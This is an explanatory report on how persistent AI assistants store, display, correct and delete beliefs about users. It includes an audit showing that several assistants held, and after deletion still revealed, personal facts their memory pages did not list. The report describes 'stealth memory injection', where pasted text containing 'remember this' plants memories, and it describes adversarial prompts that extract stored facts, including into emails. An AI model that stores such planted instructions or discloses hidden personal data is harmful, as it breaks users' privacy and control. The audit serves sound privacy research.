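# Letting users inspect and correct what a persistent AI agent believes about them

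## What does a persistent assistant believe about its user, and where are those beliefs kept?

A persistent AI assistant is a conversational program that carries information about its user from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) all do this in some form, and the information affects how they answer questions, search the web, recommend things and carry out tasks. OpenAI introduced the ability in early 2024. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) reports that Google followed in February 2025, xAI in April and Anthropic in August.

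A persistent assistant accumulates beliefs about its user, such as where she lives, what she can afford, and what she refuses to eat. A *belief* here is anything the assistant treats as true of the user when it answers or acts, whether she stated it herself or the system inferred it from things she said or did. A wrong belief can harm the user even if she never sees it, so it matters where beliefs are stored and whether she can access them.

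### Why the model alone remembers nobody

The large language model that writes an assistant's replies keeps no record of the people who use it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary conversations don't change them. For each reply, the model works from its *context window*, the text it receives as input, which normally holds the current conversation and some instructions from the company.

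Even within a single chat, the model relies on outside software to supply the earlier messages. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as "stateless", so a developer who wants a tenth reply has to resend the whole preceding conversation. (A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation instead, but it expires five minutes after the last request.) In a new chat, the model has no access to the old conversation unless someone sends it the text.

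An assistant that remembers people therefore needs software around the model that saves information and feeds it back later. The records this software keeps between conversations form the *memory store*. The store can greatly affect how much the assistant gets done. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a benchmark of interdependent tasks that run over several sessions. Agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while agents with only a long context window completed roughly 45%. The tasks were built to need memory, so we can infer little from the gap about one-off questions, but planning for a person over months seems much closer to the benchmark.

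### From a remark in March to a plan in October

In an invented example, a user tells her assistant in March that she is avoiding flights while she recovers from ear surgery. The assistant stores "does not fly". In October, after she has recovered, she asks it to plan a visit to her sister.

The remark has to pass through four steps before it can affect the plan: writing, storing, retrieving, and placing the result in the model's input. Du describes the cycle with two equations. With words in place of most of the symbols, they read:

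action = policy(message, R(memory, message), goals)

new memory = U(memory, message, action, feedback, reward)

The policy is the language model, R reads from memory, and U writes to and maintains it. The first equation shows that a record influences what the assistant does only if R fetches it. The second shows that the assistant's own actions flow back into memory. If it books her a train in October because of the record "does not fly", the booking may become a record that she travels by train.

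Writing a memory means choosing what to record and how to word it. In ChatGPT's first memory feature, the model did this by calling a tool named "bio". The software developer Willison reported in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (February 2024) that whatever the model sent to this tool would appear in the input of later conversations. Systems write records both at a user's request and unprompted, and they usually condense what they record. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as extracting what may prove useful later, rather than keeping the whole history word for word. In the flight case, the error has already occurred at this step, because condensing "avoiding flights while she recovers" to "does not fly" removed both the reason and the end point.

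A rule meant to protect her could make that loss more likely. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude by default does not store sensitive topics such as health. A system with a similar rule might keep the travel restriction but drop the surgery that explained it.

An assistant's records may be plain sentences, rows in a database, a graph that links people and places, or *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Storing them well includes merging duplicates, settling contradictions and discarding what no longer applies. Du stresses that adding each new record to the end of a list is not enough. Suppose the assistant has stored "does not fly", and in June the user mentions that she has just flown to Lisbon. A system that only appends now holds two contradictory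 records, and which one it acts on in October depends on which it happens to retrieve. A good system also keeps *provenance*, the record of which conversation, file or inference a belief came from. Someone looking at "does not fly" could then trace it back to an operation in March.

In October, the system has to find the few records, out of perhaps hundreds, that are relevant to visiting the user's sister. A common method turns the user's message into an embedding and retrieves the records nearest to it. Du points out that the message itself often makes a poor search query. Someone who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the error log from two sessions ago, but the most similar-sounding sentence may be in a different record. Similarly, "Plan a visit to my sister" does not mention flying. Some systems therefore have a model rewrite the request, or run several searches and combine the results.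 A system need not retrieve records for every message. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the response.

The last step puts the retrieved records, such as "does not fly", into the model's context window alongside the new request, typically as snippets of text or a short summary. The records can affect what the assistant does before any answer appears. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use remembered details to write web searches, for instance a user's diet when it looks for restaurants. An assistant that uses "does not fly" the same way might search for trains but not flights.

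Users usually do not see this added text and may notice it only when something odd turns up. Willison (2025) reports in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* that he asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume and got a picture with a large sign he had not requested, reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT cited his earlier mentions of the town. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence about the cause, but the prompt contained no place name.

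### Four places where a belief can sit

Beliefs about the user are easiest to inspect when they are kept in an explicit list. A *saved memory* is a single stored statement about the user, such as "does not fly", that she can read, change or delete. ChatGPT's original memory worked this way. Claude's current memory comes close. It saves separate topics as the user chats, and she can edit each one. A saved memory is stored separately from the conversation it came from, so deleting the conversation does not necessarily delete the memory.

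Other systems write a running summary in the background. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of the June 2026 update, describes "dreaming" as a background process that draws on many past conversations, synthesises what ChatGPT should know about the user and revises it over time. OpenAI's reason for the change was that saved memories tend to go stale. Anthropic has gone the other way, from a summary rewritten every 24 hours to the editable topics, and keeps the older system only for some enterprise customers.

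Users can see and correct only part of a background summary. They can read a *memory summary*, an overview that the system writes for them, and enter corrections in it. OpenAI describes this overview as high-level and says that it may leave details out. The assistant also uses *chat-history memory*, information drawn from past conversations that has no separate visible entry. In May 2025, before ChatGPT had its present summary page, Willison used a specially worded prompt to make it print what it had gathered about him. The output described him as "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans" and included counts of his messages by "interaction quality". Because the system will rewrite the summary, a correction lasts only if the next version takes account of it.

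Beliefs can also come from past chats and connected files that the system searches on demand. Claude can search a user's old conversations, and the search appears in the chat as a visible step. In September 2025, Willison contrasted this with ChatGPT, which at that time automatically put details of earlier conversations into every new one. With the user's permission, Gemini can also use data from her Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. The user can open and read any of these sources, but she won't find the belief there, because the system forms it only while preparing an answer. For example, it may conclude from a rail ticket in her inbox that she prefers trains, but there is no stored entry saying so that she could delete. She can instead remove the source or disconnect the app. Google tells users to delete the relevant chats as well as disconnect the app, since either one could supply the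 same fact again.

The least accessible place for these beliefs is the model's activations, the large arrays of numbers it computes as it processes a conversation. These may encode guesses about the user that exist nowhere as text. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term *user model* for the inferences a model makes about its user during an interaction. In one of its test cases, a user says they like the gym and heavy weights, and the model then has to fill in a gender in a mock encyclopedia entry.

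Ordinary users cannot read or edit a model's activations, though what they say next may change them. Researchers with access to a model's internals have tried to read them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained simple classifiers to recover a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from activations. However, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the wording of the conversations predicts these attributes almost as well, so we cannot tell from the published accuracies whether the model holds such a picture of its user.

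Saved memories, background summaries and searchable sources are all stored outside the model, which makes them easier to govern. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu et al., 2026) rates external stores as having the strongest support for provenance, permissions and deletion logs, and memory held inside a model as having the weakest. Designers still have to build that support, because a file can be editable even if the user has no way to open it.

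### What the word "belief" claims

An assistant can have beliefs in a technical sense that does not require experience or understanding. In the mathematics of decision-making under uncertainty, an agent that cannot observe the true state of the world acts on a *belief state*, a summary of its past observations. Du applies this to assistants, treating the memory store as the belief state and the user's actual circumstances as the hidden state. Han and colleagues similarly warn that the use of terms borrowed from psychology, such as episodic memory, is not evidence that a model's memory is equivalent to a person's.

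In the classical mathematics, a belief state is a set of probabilities that shift with each new observation. A stored note such as "Does not fly", by contrast, has no probability or expiry date unless the system's designers provide for them.

Since a belief is defined here as what the assistant treats as true when it answers or acts, asking it what it remembers is an incomplete test. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives an assistant the same preference over several sessions, then tests separately whether the assistant knows the preference and whether it acts on it. An assistant might recite "you can fly again" on request and still plan around the old restriction, in which case it still holds the old belief under this definition. A record that the system never retrieves has no effect on its answers or actions, even if the record looks alarming on a settings page.

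### Ways a belief goes wrong, and ways to change it

An *inferred belief* is one that the user never stated but the system derived from what she said or did. In a harmless example from Du, a user corrects a date format three times, and the system records that she prefers day before month. The inference is probably right, but she may not know that the record exists.

A *stale belief* was true when the system stored it but is no longer true. In OpenAI's example, a traveller asks for dinner in Singapore, goes home, and later gets late-night suggestions for Singapore. "Does not fly" is also stale by October. That record was poor from the start because it left out the condition under which the system should stop relying on it.

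The user can respond to a belief in several ways. A *correction* changes the belief, whether she edits it in a settings page or tells the assistant "I can fly again". *Suppression* tells the assistant not to use or mention a belief but leaves its source in place, as with ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again". *Deletion* removes a stored record or the source behind it. It may not remove every copy, because the same fact can be in a saved memory, a summary, an old chat and an email. Deletion also doesn't replace the old belief, so an assistant that loses "does not fly" still hasn't learned that she can fly again.

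*Propagation* is the spread of a correction to everything that depended on the old belief, including later recommendations and actions. OpenAI uses the word more narrowly when it warns that deletions and memory updates can take time to propagate through its systems.

The visit to the sister shows why the wider sense is needed. The *option set* is all the choices that would meet the user's request, here every reasonable way of getting there, including flights. The *shortlist* is the part of that set which the assistant shows her or acts on. While the assistant applies the belief "does not fly", the shortlist may contain only trains and coaches, and it can still look like a complete answer. If she corrects the belief, the settings page may change at once, but the correction has propagated only if the next search includes flights.

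## What can users see and change in current assistants?

By late 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each had a settings page where users could read and change what the assistant remembered about them. ChatGPT shows a user looking for the stored note "does not fly" a written overview and takes corrections to it. Gemini lets her rewrite the line herself, and Claude lists separate topics that she can open one at a time. Controls such as "delete" and "off" also don't do the same thing in every product.

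### ChatGPT: from a list to a written summary

When OpenAI launched memory in April 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories. It added to the list only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. Users could open the list in settings, search it, and delete any item. OpenAI later compared the experience to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The memory was poor, but the list showed users everything ChatGPT carried into the next chat, apart from instructions they had written themselves.

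Users had to keep the list up to date themselves. OpenAI acknowledges in an FAQ, quoted by the technology site Thurrott, that saved memories went stale and could contradict each other. ChatGPT might store both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle", with nothing to indicate which one should shape a training plan.

In April 2025 OpenAI added chat-history memory, using the first version of dreaming. Users could turn it off with a new "Reference chat history" switch, next to the one for saved memories, but the list of saved memories did not show what chat-history memory contained. At that time, Willison needed a specially worded prompt to see what ChatGPT had gathered about him.

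The June 2026 update, which OpenAI calls Dreaming V3, made the background process the main memory and added a page for it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can type a correction into a text field, or highlight a passage and say what is wrong with it. They can also add facts about themselves and tell ChatGPT which topics to raise and when. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT in a chat about anything the summary leaves out, but the model then composes an answer rather than letting users open the record itself.

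Users can now see more of what ChatGPT has learned than they could with the old list, but they have less control over any single item. Those who prefer the older system, which OpenAI now calls the legacy experience, can return to it where the option is available. Depending on the plan, it can include search, sorting, automatic prioritisation and a version history. Switching between the two systems does not delete any chats.

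OpenAI first released the new system to paying Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. It said that it had reduced the computing needed to serve free users by a factor of about five, and that it planned to extend the system to them and to other countries over the following weeks.

### OpenAI's test results for Dreaming

OpenAI tested three generations of ChatGPT's memory on the paid plans: saved memories alone (2024), saved memories with the first version of dreaming (2025), and Dreaming V3 (2026). It checked whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows her preferences, and accounts for the passage of time.

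The recall test uses prompts that ChatGPT can answer well only if it remembers something. In OpenAI's example, an underwater photographer asks what he needs to buy for automatic flash exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves him to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names his camera, housing and two types of flash, and recommends a specific trigger that suits one of the flashes. OpenAI's example for preferences is a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas without repeating that she is vegetarian. The time test uses prompts whose right answer changes over time, so "You're going to Singapore in July" has to become "You went to Singapore in July" once the month is over.

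The Decoder reports the scores:

| OpenAI's own test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4%* | not reported | 71.3% |
| Staying current | not reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

*The Decoder does not date this starting value. OpenAI's description of the three generations suggests 2024.

The Decoder's figures show that freshness rose 22.9 points over the last year, compared with 14.9 for recall. This is the only comparison in its figures that supports its claim that freshness was the biggest gain.

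These are a company's tests of its own product, so I would read them mainly as evidence of the direction of change. Even taken at face value, they show ChatGPT failing about one recall prompt in six and one time-sensitive prompt in four, which leaves users many errors to catch. None of the three tests measures whether a correction lasts, so the scores may leave out the failures that matter most to a user reading her summary. A system could do well on all three and still bring back "does not fly" after she had fixed it.

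### Gemini: a summary the user can rewrite

Google's Memory summary reached users in autumn 2026. Before that, people could review and delete their Gemini chats but had no easy way to find out what Gemini had learned from them, as Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* points out.

Google Gemini users can open a summary of what it remembers about them in settings, under "Personal Intelligence", or ask "What do you know about me?" Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes the summary as a bulleted list of major details, sorted into categories such as personal data, career and interests, and often including the names of the user's pets. Users can rewrite or delete any line in edit mode, or type a request into a box at the bottom of the window and let Gemini make the change. Either way, the change takes effect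 when they click "Save".

Direct editing lets her control the wording, which is where the flight belief first went wrong. She could replace "does not fly" with "avoided flights while recovering from ear surgery; can fly again since August". If she only asks for a correction, the system decides how to phrase the new belief and may drop the same details again.

Requests have an advantage when the user isn't sure what she wants to say. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* reports that Gemini asks follow-up questions when a request is unclear. The reviewer had a mistake to correct because Gemini had confused his real interests with experiments he had run on the chatbot for work.

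Gemini also keeps a dated memory history. Engadget describes it as a log of the changes the user makes, while TechRadar says more broadly that it shows when information was added or modified. A user could learn from this history that a later rewrite had undone her correction only if it includes the system's updates as well as her own edits.

Gemini stores instructions that the user has asked it to keep separately from the Memory summary. In some regions these are called "Saved info". Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Remember that I don’t own a car" as an example, and the user can add, edit or delete these instructions on a separate page. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, they stay until the user deletes them. Someone who saved that example, later bought a car and corrected only the Memory summary could therefore leave the old instruction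 in effect.

Gemini can run longer tasks on a remote computer, where it also saves text files, code and other information about the task. Google warns that these files can include sensitive details from connected apps. Users can manage the files in the task settings.

Reports differ slightly on who can use the Memory summary. Tom's Guide says Google requires users to be adults in the United States with a paid AI plan, though its reviewer got in on a free account. He could open the page only in a browser, not in the mobile app. The Polish site Geekweek, in *Sztuczna inteligencja zdradza, co o tobie wie*, gives the paid plan as a condition for users in the United States and says Google doesn't offer the feature in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria.

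### Claude: separate topics and separate projects

Anthropic's first memory for Claude was a written synthesis that users could change by talking to Claude. Anthropic promised that users would see the "actual synthesis" rather than "vague summaries", according to Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade*. In August 2026 it replaced the synthesis for most users with short files, one per topic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that the settings page lists everything Claude remembers. OpenAI does not claim that its own memory summary is complete.

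The user selects a topic to read it, and can then edit or delete it. To edit it, she describes the change in a prompt bar and Claude carries it out, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. She can also tell Claude in a chat to remember, change or forget something, and Anthropic says the update applies from her next conversation. An error should be easier to find in a short topic than in several paragraphs of prose, provided the system has filed it where she would look. For example, "does not fly" could plausibly be filed under travel, health or family.

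Claude also keeps a memory for each *project*, a workspace that groups related chats and files. Project memories used to be separate, so that details from work would not appear in personal chats. Now, by default, Claude uses both the project's memory and the user's general memory inside a project, and what it learns there can appear in chats outside. To keep a project's memory separate, the user has to turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page. A long-standing user could easily miss this change, because the feature has the same name and still appears to be separate.

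The August update also linked the memory settings for ordinary chat and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating longer pieces of work. The two now share memory when Cowork runs in the cloud. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) notes that users cannot keep memory on in chat while blocking Cowork from using it. They can turn memory off for a single task, but only before the task starts. A belief Claude formed from a passing remark in chat may therefore affect a budget or travel booking it prepares later, when the user is paying less attention.

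Memory is on by default for Claude's free and individual paid plans. In companies, the account owner decides whether it is available. Whether it is on by default for each employee depends on when the organisation was created, and the cutoff is usually 31 October 2026.

### Memory in plain files

Some agents keep their memory in ordinary files that users can open without a settings page. Reece (2026), a software developer who reviewed his ChatGPT memories after the June update, contrasted them with two such systems, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the self-hosted, open-source agent OpenClaw. Both use many plain-text Markdown files, an approach he found "fairly transparent".

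Storing memory as text files gives users most of the controls that the other companies have had to build. Anyone with access to the folder can search every file for a word such as "fly", then edit or delete the sentence that contains it. People who already use version-control software can get a dated history of every change, including the agent's. Users read the files directly, so they don't depend on a summary by the agent that could leave something out.

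The user still needs to know where the files are and be willing to read them, which is easier for a developer than for someone planning a holiday. Even then, the files don't show which lines the agent used for a given answer.

### Sources beneath an answer

Settings pages show what an assistant may use, but users usually discover an error when they get an odd answer. When ChatGPT draws on personal context, a "Sources" entry may appear below the reply and point to a past chat, a saved memory, an instruction the user wrote, a file or a connected email. The user can open the item and, depending on what it is, correct it, delete it or mark it as not relevant.

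This could help a lot with the October trip. If ChatGPT suggested only trains and listed the March conversation as a source, the user could connect the missing flights with her old remark without having to suspect a faulty memory and look for it in settings. Listing sources is the closest these products come to provenance that an ordinary user can follow.

OpenAI warns that the sources may not show every factor that shaped a response, so a user who sees an empty list, or only harmless items, cannot conclude that no other belief played a part. The sources also disappear when a user shares a conversation by link, so a friend who receives a travel plan this way cannot see which personal details went into it.

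Claude offers something narrower. When it searches earlier conversations, it links to the ones it cites and lets users delete them. Anthropic describes these citations for chat search, not for saved topics, and a belief like "does not fly" would more likely be saved as a topic.

### The controls compared

A dash in the table means that neither the company's help pages nor the reviews above mention such a control. The entries for OpenClaw mostly follow from its use of plain text files.

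| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the user sees** | Prose summary, which may omit details | Bulleted summary by category | List of topics, each a short file | The files themselves |
| **Editing** | By request, in the summary or in chat | Direct, line by line, or by request | By request, in a topic or in chat | Direct, in a text editor |
| **Deleting** | Single items, or all remembered information in the summary | Any line | Any topic, or everything through a reset | Any text or file |
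| **Suppressing** | "Don't mention this again", or an instruction in chat | — | — | — |
| **Sources shown with an answer** | Chats, saved memories, instructions, files and emails; may be incomplete | — | Past chats that Claude searched | — |
| **Change history** | For legacy saved memories, on some plans | Yes, with dates | — | If the user keeps versions |
| **Availability** | Varies by plan and region | Limited by region; paid plan officially required in the US | All individual plans; owners decide for organisations | Open-source software |

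Of the three commercial assistants, Gemini has the best editing tools, and ChatGPT does the best job of linking an answer to its sources.

### What suppression, deletion and the off switch leave behind

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place, and OpenAI says only that it reduces future references to the information. The label also doesn't make clear whether ChatGPT stops using the belief or only stops mentioning it. If the subject is painful, the user may only want ChatGPT to stop mentioning it. With "does not fly", that could make matters worse. If the assistant kept planning around the belief without mentioning it, she would lose her best clue to the missing flights. OpenAI's help page also suggests telling ChatGPT not to use the information in future responses, which seems safer, though in this case it would be better to correct the belief.

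Deleting a chat has different effects in different products. Google recommends it as the way to stop Gemini from personalising answers with something from that chat. In Claude, memories from a deleted chat remain until the user deletes them separately under "Topics". ChatGPT's saved memories also remain after the chat is deleted, so OpenAI tells users to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps for other copies.

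Deleting a memory doesn't remove the information everywhere either. TechRadar notes that removing a detail from Gemini's Memory summary leaves the original conversation in place, and deleting a saved memory from ChatGPT leaves every mention of it in past chats. If the user deletes an old rail ticket from a connected app such as Gmail, Google says her experience in Gemini may not change for days.

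The off switches are the most confusing controls, because turning memory off doesn't always delete what is already stored. Claude makes this clearer by offering two options. "Pause memory" keeps everything stored but stops Claude from using or adding to it, while "Reset memory" permanently deletes it all, including project memories. According to Engadget, turning off Gemini's Memory only stops it from saving new facts, and the old ones stay until the user edits the summary or deletes the chats.

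ChatGPT has several memory controls with different effects. If the user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules the information ChatGPT remembered from past chats to be deleted within 30 days, but her saved memories and the chats themselves remain. Turning off "Reference saved memories" turns off both kinds of memory. "Delete and turn off memory", in the menu of the newer summary page, deletes the remembered information shown there but not the chats. If she later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from those chats, so the remark from March could produce "does not fly" again.

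By contrast, when a user pauses Claude's memory and later resumes it, Claude does not add the conversations held during the pause to memory. Saved memory and chat search have separate switches, so a user who wants Claude to stop drawing on past conversations has to turn off both. A chat started with memory off neither uses memory nor adds to it, but it stays in the user's history, where Claude can find it in a search from another conversation.

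In June 2026, Thurrott reported that ChatGPT's temporary chats would not use existing memories. By late October, OpenAI's help page said they could, unless the user selected "Unpersonalized" before starting the chat. Temporary chats create no memories with either setting, but if the user saves one, it becomes a regular chat, and ChatGPT may draw on it later.

The owner of a company's Claude account can turn memory off for the whole organisation. Claude then stops using the stored entries but doesn't delete them, and it can use them again if the owner turns memory back on. While memory is off, employees can't see or delete what Claude has stored about them.

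## Does the display show everything, and does deletion remove it?

ChatGPT's memory summary leaves things out. According to OpenAI's help page, it may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually.

The note "does not fly" could be left out of the summary for any of these reasons. In July, with no trip planned, the system might rank a travel restriction as too minor to include. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable, but a restriction that began with surgery could plausibly qualify. If ChatGPT infers the restriction from the March conversation each time it needs it, there is no separate item for the summary to list.

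Gemini's page also seems to be selective. TechRadar's reviewer took the word "summary" as a reminder that Gemini probably holds a lot more.

Users can't tell from these descriptions how much is missing, and they can't open the memory store to compare. But an outsider can tell an assistant a known set of facts, look at what its page shows, and then question it about each fact.

### Planting facts in five assistants

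In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) did this in June and July 2026 with free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika. They also considered Perplexity and Meta AI, but both dropped long-term memory during the study.

The researchers invented two people, or *personas*, and gave them 83 kinds of personal attribute in 11 categories, from name and birthplace to income, blood type, bankruptcy and drug use. They chose unusual values, such as a particular rare illness in a young adult, because an assistant would be less likely to guess these than something common, such as a liking for pizza. Security researchers call such planted values *canaries*. The team used GPT-2, an early language model, to check that the values were harder to predict than common alternatives.

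Another language model wrote the conversations in which the personas mentioned these facts, about 13 per persona, each 10 to 14 turns long. The conversations covered everyday tasks such as drafting an email or planning expenses, and included some typos and unfinished sentences. The personas never asked the assistant to remember anything. An automated browser typed the messages into the assistants' ordinary web pages because the developer interfaces don't include these memory features.

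In a variant, the persona pasted in text about herself, such as an old email, containing a phrase like "remember this". She then asked the assistant to rewrite or summarise it. The researchers assume that such a user wants help with the text and doesn't want it stored. They call the technique *stealth memory injection*.

After the conversations, the researchers tested the assistants in three states:

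- with all memory in place
- with the chats deleted but the saved memory kept
- with both deleted

In each state they recorded the visible memory page, if there was one. They asked the assistant "What do you remember about me?" and asked about each attribute by name. They also tried indirect prompts, such as a task the assistant could complete only if it had the attribute, or an urgent demand to finish a sentence beginning "my … is". The audit took about 3,800 conversations and 400 hours.

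Jarin and colleagues count an attribute as *stored* if it turned up at least once, either on the page or in an answer to a direct question. Their *leakage rate* is the share of all replies that gave the correct value. When ChatGPT was asked about specific attributes after the chats were deleted, 71% of them turned up at least once, but only 35% of the replies gave the correct value. A user who asks once and gets a "no" has therefore learned little about what ChatGPT has stored.

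GPT-4.1 checked whether each reply contained the planted value. On 500 replies that two people had labelled, its labels matched theirs 99% of the time.

### How much the visible pages left out

The table gives the results after ordinary conversations, with the chats deleted and the saved memory kept. All figures are shares of the 83 attributes.

| | Stored (found by any method) | On the visible page | In answers to the general question | In answers about specific attributes |
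|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Replika | 59.0% | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Mean | 48.9% | 20.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

*The last column adds the published gaps to the visible shares. Replika's stored share and the last three means also follow by arithmetic from published figures.*

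ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 attributes and showed 33 of them. In one of the paper's examples, it disclosed a persona's drug use when asked, although nothing about drugs appeared on the memory page. Claude's page was the most complete, showing 21 of the 26 attributes the researchers could find by any method. That fits Anthropic's promise at the time to show users the synthesis Claude actually worked from.

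The paper's headline figure is a mean gap of 21.2 percentage points, across the five assistants, between what specific questions brought up and what the pages showed. This understates what the pages left out, because some attributes appeared only in answers to the general question. The mean gap between everything found and everything visible is 28.2 points.

When the persona pasted text with a "remember" phrase, the pages showed more, but most assistants also stored more. Copilot's page went from showing none of the attributes to showing 39.8%, while the share it stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. Claude's stored share rose from 31.3% to 47.0%. It had kept no identifiers, such as legal names, phone numbers and email addresses, after the ordinary conversations, but it kept half of them after the pasted texts. The headline gap widened slightly, to 25.5 points.

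A user could easily give the assistant an outdated belief by accident. If she pasted in an old message to her sister that read "remember, I can't fly until the doctor says so" and asked for a politer version, the assistant might store the restriction months after it had ended.

### What the visibility gap can and cannot tell users today

The mean headline gap depends heavily on Gemini and Copilot, which showed nothing after the ordinary conversations. Without them, it would be 13.6 points.

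Gemini's zero also has a simple explanation. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026), the memory page used to list only what users had expressly asked Gemini to save, and the Memory summary arrived in autumn 2026, after the audit. The personas had made no such requests in their ordinary conversations, so the old page would have been empty. The display was still poor, since Gemini could give the right value for 25 attributes when asked, but the audit did not measure how complete the new summary is.

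The other displays have changed too. The researchers cleared ChatGPT's memory with the "delete all" option under saved memories, which suggests that their accounts had the older list. OpenAI gave the new summary to paying users in the United States first, and the audit used free accounts. Claude's separate topics arrived in August, a month after the data collection ended. So the audit is strong evidence that assistants can hold much more than they show, but its percentages apply to pages that many users no longer have.

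Some of the hidden attributes may not have been stored as separate records. The 83 attributes overlap, since they include both age and date of birth, and both ZIP code and state. If the page shows a ZIP code but not the state, the assistant can still work out the state when asked, and the audit would count it as stored but not visible. The effect on the user is similar to that of a hidden record, because the assistant can act on something the page doesn't list. But displaying every record would not close this part of the gap.

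Jarin and colleagues also don't describe a control account, which would be a fresh account asked the same questions without ever having received the personas' facts. Without one, we don't know how many correct answers were guesses. A lucky guess is unlikely for an unusual illness or surname, but more likely for gender or marital status, which have few possible answers.

### What remained after deletion

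To test deletion, the researchers deleted the chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours, and asked the same questions again. The next table gives the leakage rate for questions about specific attributes. "Before" means they had deleted the chats but not yet the saved memories.

| | Ordinary chats: before | After | Pasted text: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
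| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |

*Replika's "before" figures follow from the published means.*

Deletion worked well for Claude after ordinary chats. Its remaining rate of 0.6% is below the judge's error rate of about 1%, so the true rate may be zero. ChatGPT's rate fell by only about a quarter. Its replies after deletion still included a persona's ulcerative colitis, her estrangement from her parents and the approval of her work visa. Replika's replies still mentioned self-harm and mental health problems.

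The missing control account matters here too, but the Claude and Gemini results partly make up for it. Both were tested with the same questions about the same odd values, and after deletion their rates on ordinary chats were close to zero, so guessing alone evidently rarely produces the right answer. ChatGPT might guess more readily than the other two, and only a test on a fresh ChatGPT account could rule that out. Even so, it is unlikely to have guessed ulcerative colitis.

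A more serious doubt is whether the researchers waited long enough. They waited 48 hours because providers warn that deletions take time to spread through their systems, but OpenAI's chat retention policy schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI's memory help page gives no deadline for deleted memories, though it says the company may keep logs of them for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. The audit shows that ChatGPT could still produce deleted facts after two days. Repeating it after a month or more would show whether ChatGPT still can.

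Gemini's results suggest that waiting helps. The researchers had no option in their accounts to delete all of Gemini's memories, so they could only repeat the steps for deleting chats from the earlier test. Even so, leakage after ordinary chats fell from 10.3% to zero. The extra time is a likely reason, though Google may also have changed something in between.

Copilot's figures are harder to explain. Deletion made almost no difference after ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after the pasted texts. With only two personas, a deletion that failed or ran late on one account can shift the average a lot, so I would not rank the assistants by these numbers. They do show that a user can use every delete option she can find and still get the old fact back two days later, sometimes on one account but not another.

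If the user deletes "does not fly" this way, the safest check is to wait a few weeks and then ask for a trip where flying is the obvious choice. The agent may still act on the belief even if the memory page is empty.

Some uses of her information fall outside these controls. OpenAI says that turning off memory doesn't stop limited uses of context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations. When a user disconnects an app such as Gmail, ChatGPT loses access to the app but keeps past conversations that used material from it. An itinerary that ChatGPT had copied from her inbox into a chat would remain in that chat.

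### Stored facts in outgoing emails

An agent can also reveal a hidden belief to other people. Jarin and colleagues tested this with Gemini, the only one of the five that sent emails by itself during their experiments. They left all its memory in place after the pasted-text conversations and prompted it to email an outside recipient. They counted an attribute as leaked if it appeared in the email but not in the current conversation, which left Gemini's memory as the only likely source.

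Gemini disclosed the attribute in 31.9% of cases, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once. The emails included a home address, the mother's maiden name, a persona's immigration status and an emergency procedure after a miscarriage. Identifiers leaked less often, at a rate of about 10%.

The 31.9% comes from prompts that could draw the information out, including adversarial ones, so it is not the share of ordinary emails that would leak something. The researchers present the test as a proof of concept. The result matters here because Gemini's memory page showed none of these attributes, so the recipient of an email could read a stored belief that the page had never shown the user.

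### Asking the assistant is a different test from reading the page

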